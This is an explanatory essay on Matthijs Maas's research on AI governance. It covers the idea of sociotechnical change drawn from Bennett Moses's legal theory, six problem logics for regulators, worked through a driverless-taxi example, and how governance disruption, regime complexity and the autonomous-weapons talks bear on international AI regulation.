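# Sociotechnical Change in Matthijs Maas's Research on AI Governance

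## The dissertation's question and the older idea behind it

Sociotechnical change is a term from the study of law and technology. It means a change, made possible by the use of a technology, in what people can do, how they relate to one another or who holds power. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), made it one of three "lenses", or bodies of theory, in a doctoral dissertation on how states might govern AI together.

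The difficulty behind the term is old. Lawmakers write a statute for one form of a technology, and a few years later people are using another. In 1992 the United States Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. People then made digital copies on tape, so Congress wrote the Act for tape. Most copying has since moved to the internet, and Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the Act has failed to compensate anyone for copying there. A treaty on AI would face the same problem, and treaties usually take longer to amend than statutes.

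### The dissertation and its three lenses

Maas submitted *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change: Foundations, Facets, Frameworks* to the Faculty of Law at the University of Copenhagen in September 2020 and presented it in April 2021. In an online post, *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*, Maas gives a slogan for its question, which is how to govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with governance systems that may themselves be changed. The dissertation is about advanced AI, an umbrella term for highly capable systems that could have very large effects on society. It also deals with transformative AI, which is defined by the scale of those effects, often compared with the industrial revolution, rather than by how a system works.

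The subtitle names the dissertation's three parts, which are foundations, facets and frameworks. The foundations cover what is at stake, why AI is a problem for global governance, and which instruments international law already offers. The facets are three kinds of change, each of which Maas studies through its own lens. The frameworks chapter shows step by step how to analyse an emerging AI regime, from its origins and organisation to the strategies that might keep it effective.

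Maas uses the concept of sociotechnical change to examine how new AI capabilities and uses put pressure on older treaties, institutions and norms, and when and why that pressure justifies a new instrument. Maas uses the term "governance disruption" for the ways in which AI changes the content of law, how people make and enforce it, and its political foundations. For example, states might use AI to monitor whether others are keeping a treaty, and so reach agreements they could not have reached before. Regime complexity means that several international institutions with overlapping mandates govern the same issue. It bears on whether one comprehensive treaty or several separate informal bodies would be more workable for AI.

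*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (Maas, 2021), a chapter that appeared two months after the defence, explains most clearly why Maas starts with sociotechnical change. It describes two habits among policymakers. Some consider AI one application at a time, with one set of rules for driverless cars and another for medical software. Others consider it one legal field at a time, asking how AI affects copyright or liability, for example. Maas thinks both approaches are useful but keep work on each application or field separate from the rest. He wants regulators to also ask how, when and why AI applications change what people do.

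### New conduct as the source of the trouble

That way of asking the question comes largely from Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she argued that most new technology doesn't require the law to change. For example, killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point when he mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because no law dealt specifically with churns.

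Lawyers have complained that the law lags behind railways, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), computers and the internet, and *Recurring Dilemmas* is an attempt to explain why. The word "technology" is little help, because scholars have used it for tools, factories, applied science and even legislation. Studying every case about technical objects would teach a lawyer about as little as studying "the law of the horse" by reading every case with a horse in it. Bennett Moses argues that the troublesome cases all involve new conduct. The technology available at a given time limits which actions people can perform, which objects they can make and which relationships they can form. Legal rules permit, forbid or require things within those limits. When the limits move, people start doing things that the drafters of the rules never had to consider. The electric can opener saved some time without requiring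 any change in the law, but IVF let infertile couples have a genetically related child, created an industry and produced a new object, the embryo outside the body.

The definition of technology that goes with this argument comes from Donald Schön, who in 1967 described it as any tool, technique, product or process that extends human capability. Crootof and Ard use this definition in *Structuring Techlaw* to mark out a field of legal scholarship. They cite a companion article by Bennett Moses, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), on the range of rival definitions. Bennett Moses extended the point to regulation in 2013, in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology*, where she warned against making technology a "regulatory target", meaning the thing a rule acts on.

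Maas's approach is broader than Bennett Moses's 2007 argument. She deliberately sets aside cases where technology affects the law through a long chain of effects, as when many small improvements change the economy, which then prompts a tax reform. She also leaves out changes in customs and norms. Maas includes much of this. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Maas now works, describes the first facet in *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the 2025 book that grew out of the dissertation, as change in the "uses and impacts" of AI systems. The wider scope is hard to avoid for AI, since many of the effects that worry governments, on jobs or on the balance of military power, are cumulative. But it also makes it harder to tell how much of a change a technology caused, which is fairly easy when IVF makes the frozen embryo possible and much harder when power shifts.

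### Four problems for the law

*Recurring Dilemmas* sorts the legal problems that follow new conduct into four kinds. One is that the conduct may need special rules. Nineteenth-century railways, for example, concentrated economic power and endangered both their workers and the people who lived along the line. Governments can respond to such problems with bans, limits or remedies for people who are harmed. They can also encourage new conduct, as they have by subsidising railway building and requiring health insurers to cover IVF.

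New technology can also make it uncertain how existing law applies. In the Tennessee case of *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple disagreed over what should happen to their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. The court of appeals ordered joint control. The state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the two parties' interests. IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous. Adoption aside, a child's mother had always been the woman who both contributed the egg and gave birth, so people drafting custody rules didn't need to specify which made a woman the mother.

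All law is uncertain in some cases, so Bennett Moses draws on two philosophers to show why the uncertainty created by new technology is special. H.L.A. Hart observed that a word such as "vehicle" has a clear core and a vague fringe. For example, a car is a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not be. A careful drafter can reduce this vagueness with a definition. Friedrich Waismann made the stronger claim that no definition can rule out doubt about cases nobody has yet imagined. Unforeseen technology produces this second kind of doubt, which more careful drafting does not remove.

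Rules can also cover too much or too little for their goal. If a ban on vehicles in a park is meant to keep the park quiet, it is over-inclusive when it keeps out a silent car and under-inclusive when it misses a noisy machine that hovers overhead. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book, Chesterman (2026) gives two real examples from AI. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which on its face leaves out a ship that sails itself. Many states also make it an offence to leave a car unattended, a rule that a driverless car may break by working as its makers intended. One case can raise several kinds of complaint. The ship could also be classed under uncertainty, because someone may be steering it from a desk ashore and a court would have to decide whether that person "mans" it.

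New statutes can also fit poorly. Chesterman notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Legislators accept some misfit from the start in exchange for a clear rule or a compromise. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski 2023) uses the term "sociotechnical change" for the way technology later upsets that bargain. Policymakers picture a typical setting and strike a balance to suit it, but people then use a technology in ways that change the setting, and the rule no longer serves its goals.

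The last problem is obsolescence. A rule can become obsolete because people abandon the conduct it governs, as they abandoned digital tape, or because the reason for it disappears. For example, an 1872 California provision treated a husband who lived with his wife, and was not impotent, as indisputably the father of her child. This made some sense when paternity was hard to establish, but much less after courts began to use blood tests in the 1930s, and in 1980 the state changed the rule to let such tests count. A rule may also become too expensive to enforce, as when drivers buy radar detectors to avoid speed traps.

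The usual remedy is "technology-neutral" drafting, and *Recurring Dilemmas* shows its limits. Suppose a statute requires anti-lock brakes on every car. That unfairly excludes other brakes that work as well, so the legislature requires a stopping distance instead. Then someone builds a car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislature can write a still more general rule, but someone can think of a machine that it treats unfairly too. The most general rule would be a duty to act so as to preserve human life, which would cover every future vehicle but tell a car maker almost nothing. Bennett Moses concludes that wording alone cannot keep rules fair over time, so the job falls to agencies, courts and law reform bodies. For example, when American businesses began to keep records on computers, the rules of evidence admitted a business record only if it was the original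 entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their entries, so many courts changed the rule. Few treaties have a court that could do the same, which is one reason the problem is worse at the international level, where Maas works.

Some scholars accept only the deflationary half of the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are already adequate, and that special statutes for new technologies protect incumbents, suppress experiments and soon become brittle. The Audio Home Recording Act is good evidence that such statutes become brittle. Genetic testing is evidence against relying on general rules alone, though the general rule in that case was a statute. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose impairment "limits" them, and the Supreme Court read this to mean a present limitation. A worker whose employer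 feared a future illness therefore had doubtful protection at best until Congress passed a special law on genetic discrimination in 2008.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments must also decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can steer it easily because few people depend on it, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it and users have come to depend on it, so it is hard to steer. Chesterman gives recent examples of acting too early and too late: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are now struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

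The dilemma differs from the "pacing problem", though people often confuse the two. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the pacing problem as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. A faster legislature would ease that problem, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain even for a slow technology, because legislators who act early still act in ignorance. Waismann's point about language supports the same conclusion, because a drafter cannot provide for conduct that nobody has imagined.

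The dilemma describes a tendency, and late rules are sometimes still possible. In 1842 a court in the United States held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job, partly on the theory that they were best placed to prevent accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers later made that theory obsolete, but the railways were slow to fit them, and in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Although the railways were an enormous industry by 1893, Congress required safety equipment that year and barred employers who did without it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk. Workers had died during the delay, and in 1891 President Benjamin Harrison spoke of the "fearful death rate" among railway employees.

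### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

In AI policy, the word "sociotechnical" more often has another sense. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, use it for the view that people and machines form a single system, so nobody can explain how a technology performs by looking at the machine alone. They trace the term to the Tavistock Institute, a British research group that studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large new machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were offsetting the gains. The researchers found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of its own coal, and that the machines had broken up the teams. To restore efficiency, the owner would have to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as one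 system.

In the Tavistock sense, "sociotechnical" describes a way of studying any technology at any time, including one that has not changed for decades. "Sociotechnical change" refers to an event, and a lawyer asks whether the rules written before it still fit. The two ideas are in some tension. Chen and Metcalf reject the view that technology and society are separate things that occasionally affect each other, and *Recurring Dilemmas*, where a technology arrives and the law reacts, comes close to that view. Kaminski seems aware of the objection, and corrects "technology" to "the social use of technology" in a parenthesis. In practice one can use both ideas. At the coal mine, a Tavistock researcher would ask why output had disappointed. A lawyer using Maas's approach would notice that the machines had changed who worked with whom and how anyone could measure a miner's effort, and would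 check whether a rule on pay by weight still made sense.

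## Deciding whether, when and what to regulate

Maas turns the idea of sociotechnical change into questions for regulators. What has a use of AI changed? Does the change call for new rules? If so, what kind of problem does it pose, what should the rules target, and when should governments write them? Maas develops these questions in the fourth chapter of the dissertation and in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, which became chapter 18 of *The Oxford handbook of AI governance*.

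The questions are meant to complement technology-centric approaches, which take AI one application at a time, and law-centric ones, which take it one legal field at a time. According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), technology-centric approaches exaggerate what is new about each system and miss its continuity with old problems such as market power and inequality. Under a law-centric approach, a liability lawyer asks who pays after a driverless taxi crashes and a privacy lawyer asks about its cameras, but neither has to ask whether the taxis are changing the city in ways that need a government response.

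Driverless taxis are a convenient illustration of the method, though this application is not Maas's own. Maas writes mainly about international rules, but he says in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that many of the book's insights on when, where and how to regulate AI also apply to domestic law.

Waymo's driverless cars carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week, according to Leenes (2026) in *Regulating the new*, an open textbook from Tilburg University. Suppose several cars from a similar service enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the company's driverless cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets.

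### Four layers of AI

Maas begins by distinguishing four things that people often conflate when they talk about AI. Techniques are the algorithms and methods that make a machine's decisions faster or more accurate. Capabilities are the functions these techniques produce, which can complement or replace human performance. Applications are uses of a capability in a particular field or industry. Societal effects are the changes in behaviour, relationships and power that the applications bring about.

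In Waymo's case, the techniques include machine-learning methods that train software to interpret data from a car's sensors. The capability is driving in traffic without a human, and the application is a taxi service. One effect is that passengers travel without a driver. Police officers may also have to stop cars with nobody in them, and taxi drivers may lose work.

The top layer is hard to predict from the bottom one. A technique for recognising objects in video can be used in taxis, factories or surveillance networks, and an engineer who understands a machine perfectly may not foresee how it will change society. Leenes gives the example of how railways changed timekeeping. Towns had kept their own local time, which was precise enough for daily life, but trains needed a shared and exact one. The American railway companies were slow to give up their separate times, so Buffalo at one point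 had three and Pittsburgh had six.

### Whether the effects justify new rules

A new effect may not require a new rule. Leenes, following Bennett Moses, argues that regulation must be justified by something other than the mere presence of technology, such as a market failure, a threat to rights, a risk to health, or the public's wish for democratic control.

A company's request for rules does not show that they are needed. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, urged Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules with a single national framework. Leenes remarks that companies asking for regulation usually want terms that favour them.

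The regulator must also check what the law already covers, and a new name for an activity can make this harder to see. People who thought of online shopping as "e-commerce", for example, could overlook that rules on distance selling might already apply. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the national government, holds that existing law, including consumer protection, privacy and negligence law, has dealt adequately with many of the harms that people now fear from AI. Chesterman takes a similar view of bias and safety, where governments mostly need to ensure that human rights norms and product liability law apply, but sees a real gap in the lack of international limits on AI that humans could not control.

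The Productivity Commission also wants governments to compare a technology's risks with those of a realistic alternative. For a driverless taxi, the obvious alternative is a car with a human driver. Waymo has found in its own comparisons that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That weakens the case for restricting driverless taxis on the grounds of ordinary collisions. It also means that if governments keep them off the road, some of the people who would have ridden in them will be hurt in other cars.

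Crash figures are less helpful in the imagined freeway case, in which nobody crashes but the cars do not respond properly to a road closure or to the police. Road crews and officers depend on drivers to understand their signals, even in situations that no manual describes. A fault in shared software may affect how every car in the fleet responds to these signals, whereas a human who ignores them is only one bad driver. This is a reason for public action, although a narrower one than the claim that driverless cars are dangerous.

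This step also helps a regulator decide what to leave alone. Chesterman reads Maas's lens partly as a guide to focusing regulators' limited attention on the technologies that disrupt society most. How fast Waymo's software runs may matter a great deal to its engineers, but it deserves a regulator's time only if it changes something for people on or near the road.

### Six kinds of problem

Once regulators have a reason to act, they ask what kind of problem the change presents. Maas identifies six "problem logics" that recur across AI applications, and each calls for different remedies. The names are Maas's, but the examples and remedies below are illustrations.

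A use of AI poses an ethical challenge when it conflicts with people's rights or values, even if the system works as intended. For example, the police might use face recognition to identify everyone at a lawful protest. Making the software more accurate would only make the intrusion more effective, so the remedy has to be a ban on that use or strict conditions on it, such as requiring a court's permission.

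Security threats come from people who misuse AI or attack it. For instance, a criminal might use a model to find flaws in a hospital's computers. Governments can limit who has access to the most dangerous capabilities and help the hospital fix the flaws first. They can also examine models before release. Chesterman reports that worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for such checks in 2026, though they were voluntary and the testing process was classified.

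Safety risks arise when a system fails or does something its operators did not expect, without anyone intending harm. For example, a program that recommends drug doses might get one badly wrong. The usual remedies are testing, a way for a person to override the system, mandatory accident reporting, and liability for the damage.

Structural shifts occur when a technology changes the situation in which people or states make decisions. They are harder to blame on anyone because harm can follow without any malfunction or abuse. Railways are again an example. Leenes recounts how Prussia surprised the Austrian Empire by moving 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front by rail. German planners later relied on railways in their plan to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Military AI could make speed similarly important if each side feared that its rival would decide faster. A state that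 slowed down alone might only make itself vulnerable, so the natural remedy is an agreement that binds both sides.

The fifth logic, common benefits, covers benefits AI could bring that nobody has enough incentive to provide. For example, software that predicts protein shapes could help find drugs for diseases of the very poor, but a company might see little profit in it. Governments could pay for the research or share the data it needs. A regulator who thinks only about preventing harm would miss such problems.

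Governance disruption, the last logic, means that AI unsettles the law or the institutions meant to deal with it. Leenes mentions the question of whether the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver, allows driverless cars. Possible remedies include amending the text, giving some body the authority to interpret it, and scheduling regular reviews.

A single application, such as self-driving cars, can raise all six. The imagined freeway incidents are mainly a safety problem, and barring the cars from freeways is a fairly ordinary response. Recalls are another, and Waymo has issued several to correct its software. But a recall would do nothing about a hacker who took control of the fleet, a security threat, or about the footage the cars collect of people on the pavement, an ethical challenge. If a few companies came to control most city transport, that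 would be a structural shift, and perfectly safe cars might bring it about sooner. The lower rate of injuries is a common benefit, which a city might extend by subsidising rides in places companies find unprofitable. Traffic rules that assume somebody is in the driver's seat are a case of governance disruption.

Sorting the problems this way makes it harder to treat one remedy as an answer to all of them. For example, a company can truthfully report that its cars are safe without addressing four or five other matters that concern a city.

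### What to aim at

The regulator then chooses a target, which can be any of the four layers. According to Chesterman, Maas is sceptical of banning techniques because they have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to particular harms. Bans on particular uses have a better record, but their drafters must specify the harm they want to avoid. A ban on using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support. For advanced AI, Maas proposes focusing on capabilities.

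Technical targets can also go out of date quickly. For export controls, the United States used to define a "supercomputer" by its speed. Maas notes that the government revised the threshold six times in under a decade, raising it from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. The purpose of the controls had not changed, but the number no longer identified the machines that mattered. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines this kind of failure in detail.

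Banning the machine-learning techniques behind the taxis would be absurd, because the ban would also hit countless harmless products. A rule about capability could require any driverless car to show that it recognises closures and obeys police signals before it goes on a freeway. A rule about effects could set a maximum rate of injuries per mile, which would leave engineers free to choose their methods but would miss incidents in which nobody is hurt. The imagined freeway ban works at the application layer, since it bars one operator's driverless service from freeways and lets its city rides continue.

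Governments also have to decide whom to regulate. They can act upstream, on the developers of a system, or downstream, on those who deploy and use it. The Productivity Commission suggests looking at who has the ability and the incentive to control the risk. Traffic law has mostly applied downstream, to the driver, but a passenger in a driverless taxi controls very little. The choice is easy in Waymo's case because it both develops and operates its system. It is harder when one company trains a general-purpose model and thousands of others build products on it.

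Some scholars think the law should name the technology it regulates. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that AI is so opaque and autonomous, and its risks so systemic, that general legal principles will not be enough. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* offers some evidence for this. It finds that the European Union's AI Act became significantly more future-proof because of its specific provisions for general-purpose AI models, which depart from technology neutrality.

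This is less of a problem for Maas than it first appears, because a rule can target one layer for reasons that lie in another. Governments may care about general-purpose models because of what people do with them, and still find the model the most practical thing to regulate. It would be a problem if the lens required rules to refer only to effects, but Maas's own preference for targeting capabilities shows that it does not.

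### When to act

Deciding when to regulate raises the Collingridge dilemma again. The Productivity Commission leans towards waiting, because rules based on predicted uses or "speculated harms" will probably be too broad. The history of driverless cars gives this view some support. Leenes describes the hype of the mid-2010s, the years of costs and accidents that followed, and the collapse of General Motors' Cruise, after which Waymo built a commercial service. If Congress had written detailed rules in 2016, it would have had to base them mostly on forecasts of what the industry would become.

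Waiting is a weaker strategy for some of the six problems than for others. Safety faults tend to appear early, in particular incidents, and an agency can often correct them with a recall or a suspended permit. Structural shifts build up slowly. For example, by the time a city can measure how driverless taxis have affected its bus service, passengers may have switched to the taxis and bus routes may have closed. A regulator could therefore reasonably wait for evidence about minor driving errors while acting early to preserve alternatives to the taxis.

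Governments can also make early rules easier to change. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends modular rules, continuous monitoring and several kinds of triggers for revision, instead of a text meant to last unchanged. A permit for driverless taxis, for example, could state in advance which incidents would suspend freeway driving and what the company must demonstrate to resume it.

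### Can regulators use the method?

Rayón-Viña thinks the most interesting part of the framework is the question of what kind of problem a regulator faces, but objects that answering it takes analytical skill and coordination across sectors that many public administrations lack. Staff are scarce and political pressure is strong. The taxi example supports this objection. To work through it properly, a government would need people who understand software testing, policing, privacy, labour markets and public transport, and they usually work in different departments.

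The six logics help somewhat with this. An agency that has learned to investigate accidents with driverless cars can pass on its methods to one that deals with surgical robots, because both technologies pose safety risks. Under a purely technology-centric approach, each agency might start from nothing. But an agency still has to build the first team of investigators, and the logics add work by drawing attention to problems that a narrower inquiry would leave out.

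Maas's answer is "epistemic communities", networks of people with recognised expertise on a policy question, who can bridge the gap between research and government. Rayón-Viña replies that Maas does not explore in detail how to build this capacity, or who would fund and oversee the experts. Funding and oversight matter a good deal if most of the experts work for the companies concerned. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* is somewhat encouraging, since it argues that the knowledge needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models. In the freeway case, police officers and construction crews would have some of this knowledge.

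Another difficulty, which Leenes raises, is that regulators who are told to look at a technology's context of use still need to know what to look at, and why. For a self-driving car, the absence of a driver probably matters and the colour and number of wheels do not, but the phrase "context of use" does not explain the difference. The six logics are more helpful here, because a regulator who considers safety, security and structural shifts in turn will find the missing driver relevant to each, for different reasons, and will find no reason to consider the colour.

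This help is incomplete, though, because the features that seem relevant depend partly on the issues one already has in mind, as Leenes also observes. A list of six issues widens that starting point but doesn't remove the dependence. Somebody who thought about safety only in terms of crashes could go through the whole list without asking how a taxi behaves at a police roadblock. *‘Solving for X?’* (2021), which Maas wrote with Hin-Yan Liu, one of the dissertation's supervisors, raises a similar worry. It criticises AI governance for concentrating on clear, pre-defined clusters of problems and proposes a "problem-finding" framework alongside the usual problem-solving. The six logics are broad enough to prompt some searching, but they are still defined in advance.

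People can also disagree about which category a problem belongs to. One could reasonably describe the loss of taxi drivers' jobs as a structural shift, which might call for retraining and a new tax base, or as an ethical challenge, which might call for limits on the number of driverless cars. Since the label affects the remedy, drivers and taxi companies will argue for different labels, and the method offers no neutral way to choose between them.

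The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025) supports this but proposes also assessing how far a system disrupts society, including in ways that legal regulation does not easily capture. Suppose parents began sending young children across town alone in driverless taxis. Ideas about what a child may do unsupervised might change without any accident, crime or violation of rights. Maas's method would register this as a change in behaviour at the fourth layer, but a regulator might then find no reason for a rule and move on. Marchiori and colleagues would keep it under discussion, because they see law as only one part of governance, alongside ethics and changing human practice. Their approach is therefore better at noticing such changes, but Maas's gives an agency a clearer idea of what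 to do about the ones that need a rule.

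## How the lens works with governance disruption and regime complexity

Maas uses sociotechnical change to decide what needs governing, governance disruption to work out what AI does to the legal tools, and regime complexity to find out which institutions can act. He uses all three because a government that has used the first lens to decide what to regulate may still be unable to regulate it. AI may have weakened the laws the government planned to use, and if the problem crosses borders, other states have to cooperate through some institution.

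Governance disruption is also the last of the six problem logics, so a regulator who starts with sociotechnical change will often end up examining the law itself. For example, software that imitates people's voices is a security threat because criminals can use it for fraud. It also makes that fraud harder to prove, because courts rely on recordings as evidence. Rayón-Viña lists evidence, intent and authorship among the legal ideas that AI may redefine.

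### What AI does to the law

Liu, Maas and colleagues proposed a model of this process in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020). It begins with new "affordances", the actions a technology makes possible, a concept close to Bennett Moses's idea of new conduct. When existing rules are inadequate for an affordance, the result may be legal development, displacement or destruction. Maas's book applies the same three terms to governance more broadly.

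Development means people have to adapt the law. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) draw partly on Maas to describe three ways to do so: reinterpreting an existing rule, adding to it or writing a new one. For example, states added to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic by amending it to deal with automated driving, and the European Union wrote new rules when it adopted the AI Act.

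Displacement means that AI takes over tasks that people used to do in making or applying the law. For example, a program could replace the human analysts who monitor a treaty by searching satellite images for illegal logging or undeclared missile sites. According to Chesterman, Maas surveys possible uses of this kind in arms control, human rights and environmental law. But Maas would automate only the parts of international law that are entirely uncontested. One reason is that a state that reveals enough to prove to monitors that it is keeping a treaty may also reveal military secrets. Another is that a state could tamper with the data a monitoring program learns from, so that the program overlooks what the state wants to hide.

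Destruction means that a body of rules erodes because nobody can adapt it, or because someone uses AI to attack it. Rayón-Viña gives the example of regulating cyberweapons, which have no clear physical signature. Inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missiles, so a treaty that depends on counting gives its members little assurance, and they may stop relying on it. AI can also be what the book calls an "anti-law weapon", as when a government uses it to manipulate public opinion or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

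Whether governance undergoes development or destruction often depends on politics. A gap in a treaty leads to development if the members can agree on an amendment, but it may slowly destroy the treaty if one of them benefits from the gap and blocks the amendment.

Liu and colleagues developed their model partly as an argument against "whack-a-mole" regulation, in which lawmakers respond to each AI application as it becomes notorious. They give the example of deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in pornography made without the subject's consent, and California and China passed bans later that year. Liu and colleagues object that such laws addressed the most visible harms and neglected others, such as fake text, which may be more useful in political propaganda. The debate also encouraged narrow technical solutions like automatic detection, which forgers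 soon learned to evade. Autonomous weapons and driverless cars illustrate another problem with debating each application separately. Lawyers in both fields have to decide who is liable when a machine causes harm and how to prevent one accident from setting off others, but they work within different bodies of law, the law of war and traffic law.

Virginia's law still gave some victims a remedy in 2019, which a general theory of legal disruption would not have done. Chesterman warns against exaggerating how much AI disrupts the law, and credits Maas with not doing so. Space travel created activities in places where states had no ordinary jurisdiction, whereas AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that existing law already covers. The model of legal disruption is therefore more useful for finding problems that existing laws share than for arguing that those laws should be replaced.

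### One central institution or many

Many international bodies already deal with AI, including the United Nations agencies for labour, telecommunications, shipping and aviation, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and bodies that set technical standards. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021 and 154 by national authorities. Chesterman reports a UN estimate from 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

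Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the term "regime complex" for three or more international regimes on an issue that have overlapping members and may interfere with each other. They use the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to ask whether states should replace the separate regimes that govern AI with a central institution. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, finds that global AI governance still resembles a regime complex.

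One argument for centralising AI governance is that a central body could have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental governance has no equivalent authority, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States did not amend the protocol until decades later. A central body would also save money, because poor countries and civil society groups struggle to send people to many separate meetings, and separate organisations each have to hire their own machine learning experts, who are scarce.

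However, large institutions take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more about the technology than governments do.

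A central institution may also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left, so the weaker agreement had secured its membership only temporarily.

Some considerations count both for and against having a single institution. Companies can lobby one institution more cheaply than twenty, but only powerful states and companies can afford to send representatives to all twenty. Governments with several forums to choose from may pick the one most likely to favour them, or use a new forum to escape a deadlock in an old one.

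Sociotechnical change is most relevant to what Cihon and colleagues call brittleness, which means that the features that make an institution stable also make it hard to change. Their example is the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. This weakness matters more for AI because people keep finding new uses for the technology. If states had founded an AI agency in 2019 to deal with driverless cars and face recognition, it would have needed a different mandate and staff a few years later to deal with general-purpose chatbots. A weak agency in that position could also do harm, since governments might cite it as a reason not to create a better one.

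Cihon and colleagues do not think brittleness is inevitable. Modular rules can help here too, as can scheduled renegotiation and clauses that make parts of a treaty expire. They conclude that a well-designed institution covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies coordinate themselves. The book, as Rayón-Viña reads it, leans further towards having many institutions, on the grounds that they can try different responses and adapt faster.

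This preference partly conflicts with the argument against whack-a-mole regulation. If the aviation agency, the shipping agency and a disarmament conference each deal with AI separately, they may repeat the piecemeal approach that Liu and colleagues criticise. The problem logics could help these institutions borrow each other's remedies, as they could help domestic agencies. But someone would have to organise this, and international organisations do not always want to coordinate. Cihon and colleagues mention turf wars among the environmental treaties.

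### Five steps for analysing a regime

Maas combines the lenses in a five-step framework for studying an existing or proposed AI regime. The first step is to examine the regime's origins, including why states need it and whether it is politically viable. The second is to map its layout, or "topology", including which institutions exist, what each covers and where they overlap. The third is to trace how the regime evolves, especially whether it is becoming more fragmented or more integrated. The fourth is to assess how the regime's organisation affects its effectiveness and legitimacy. The fifth is to devise strategies to make it more effective, resilient and coherent.

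Sociotechnical change matters most for a regime's origins, because a regime needs a problem to solve, and also for its evolution, because new uses of AI can outgrow its mandate. Governance disruption also affects the evolution, for example if AI makes a treaty easier to monitor or evade. Regime complexity supplies most of the concepts for the other parts of the framework. Rayón-Viña sees the framework as a reason to work out how treaties, technical bodies, private standards and temporary coalitions could operate together, instead of looking for the best institution in the abstract.

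### Autonomous weapons

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are a good test of the three lenses. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Their main sociotechnical effect is to change who decides to use force, since a commander who once approved individual strikes may now approve only a mission. This change raises several of the problem logics at once. A drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is a safety risk. Letting software decide that a person should die is an ethical challenge even if the software is accurate. Rival armies' fear of deciding too slowly again causes structural shifts.

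States are holding the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a general framework adopted in 1980. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that each of its five protocols covers a specific category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Autonomy fits this structure less well because it is a capability that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a gun turret. This poor fit may partly explain the long disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which Chesterman says have held up progress. A rule about conduct, such as requiring a person to approve any attack on human beings, would avoid part of the difficulty. But negotiators would still have to say what counts as approval, and they have also argued for years about the meaning of "meaningful human control".

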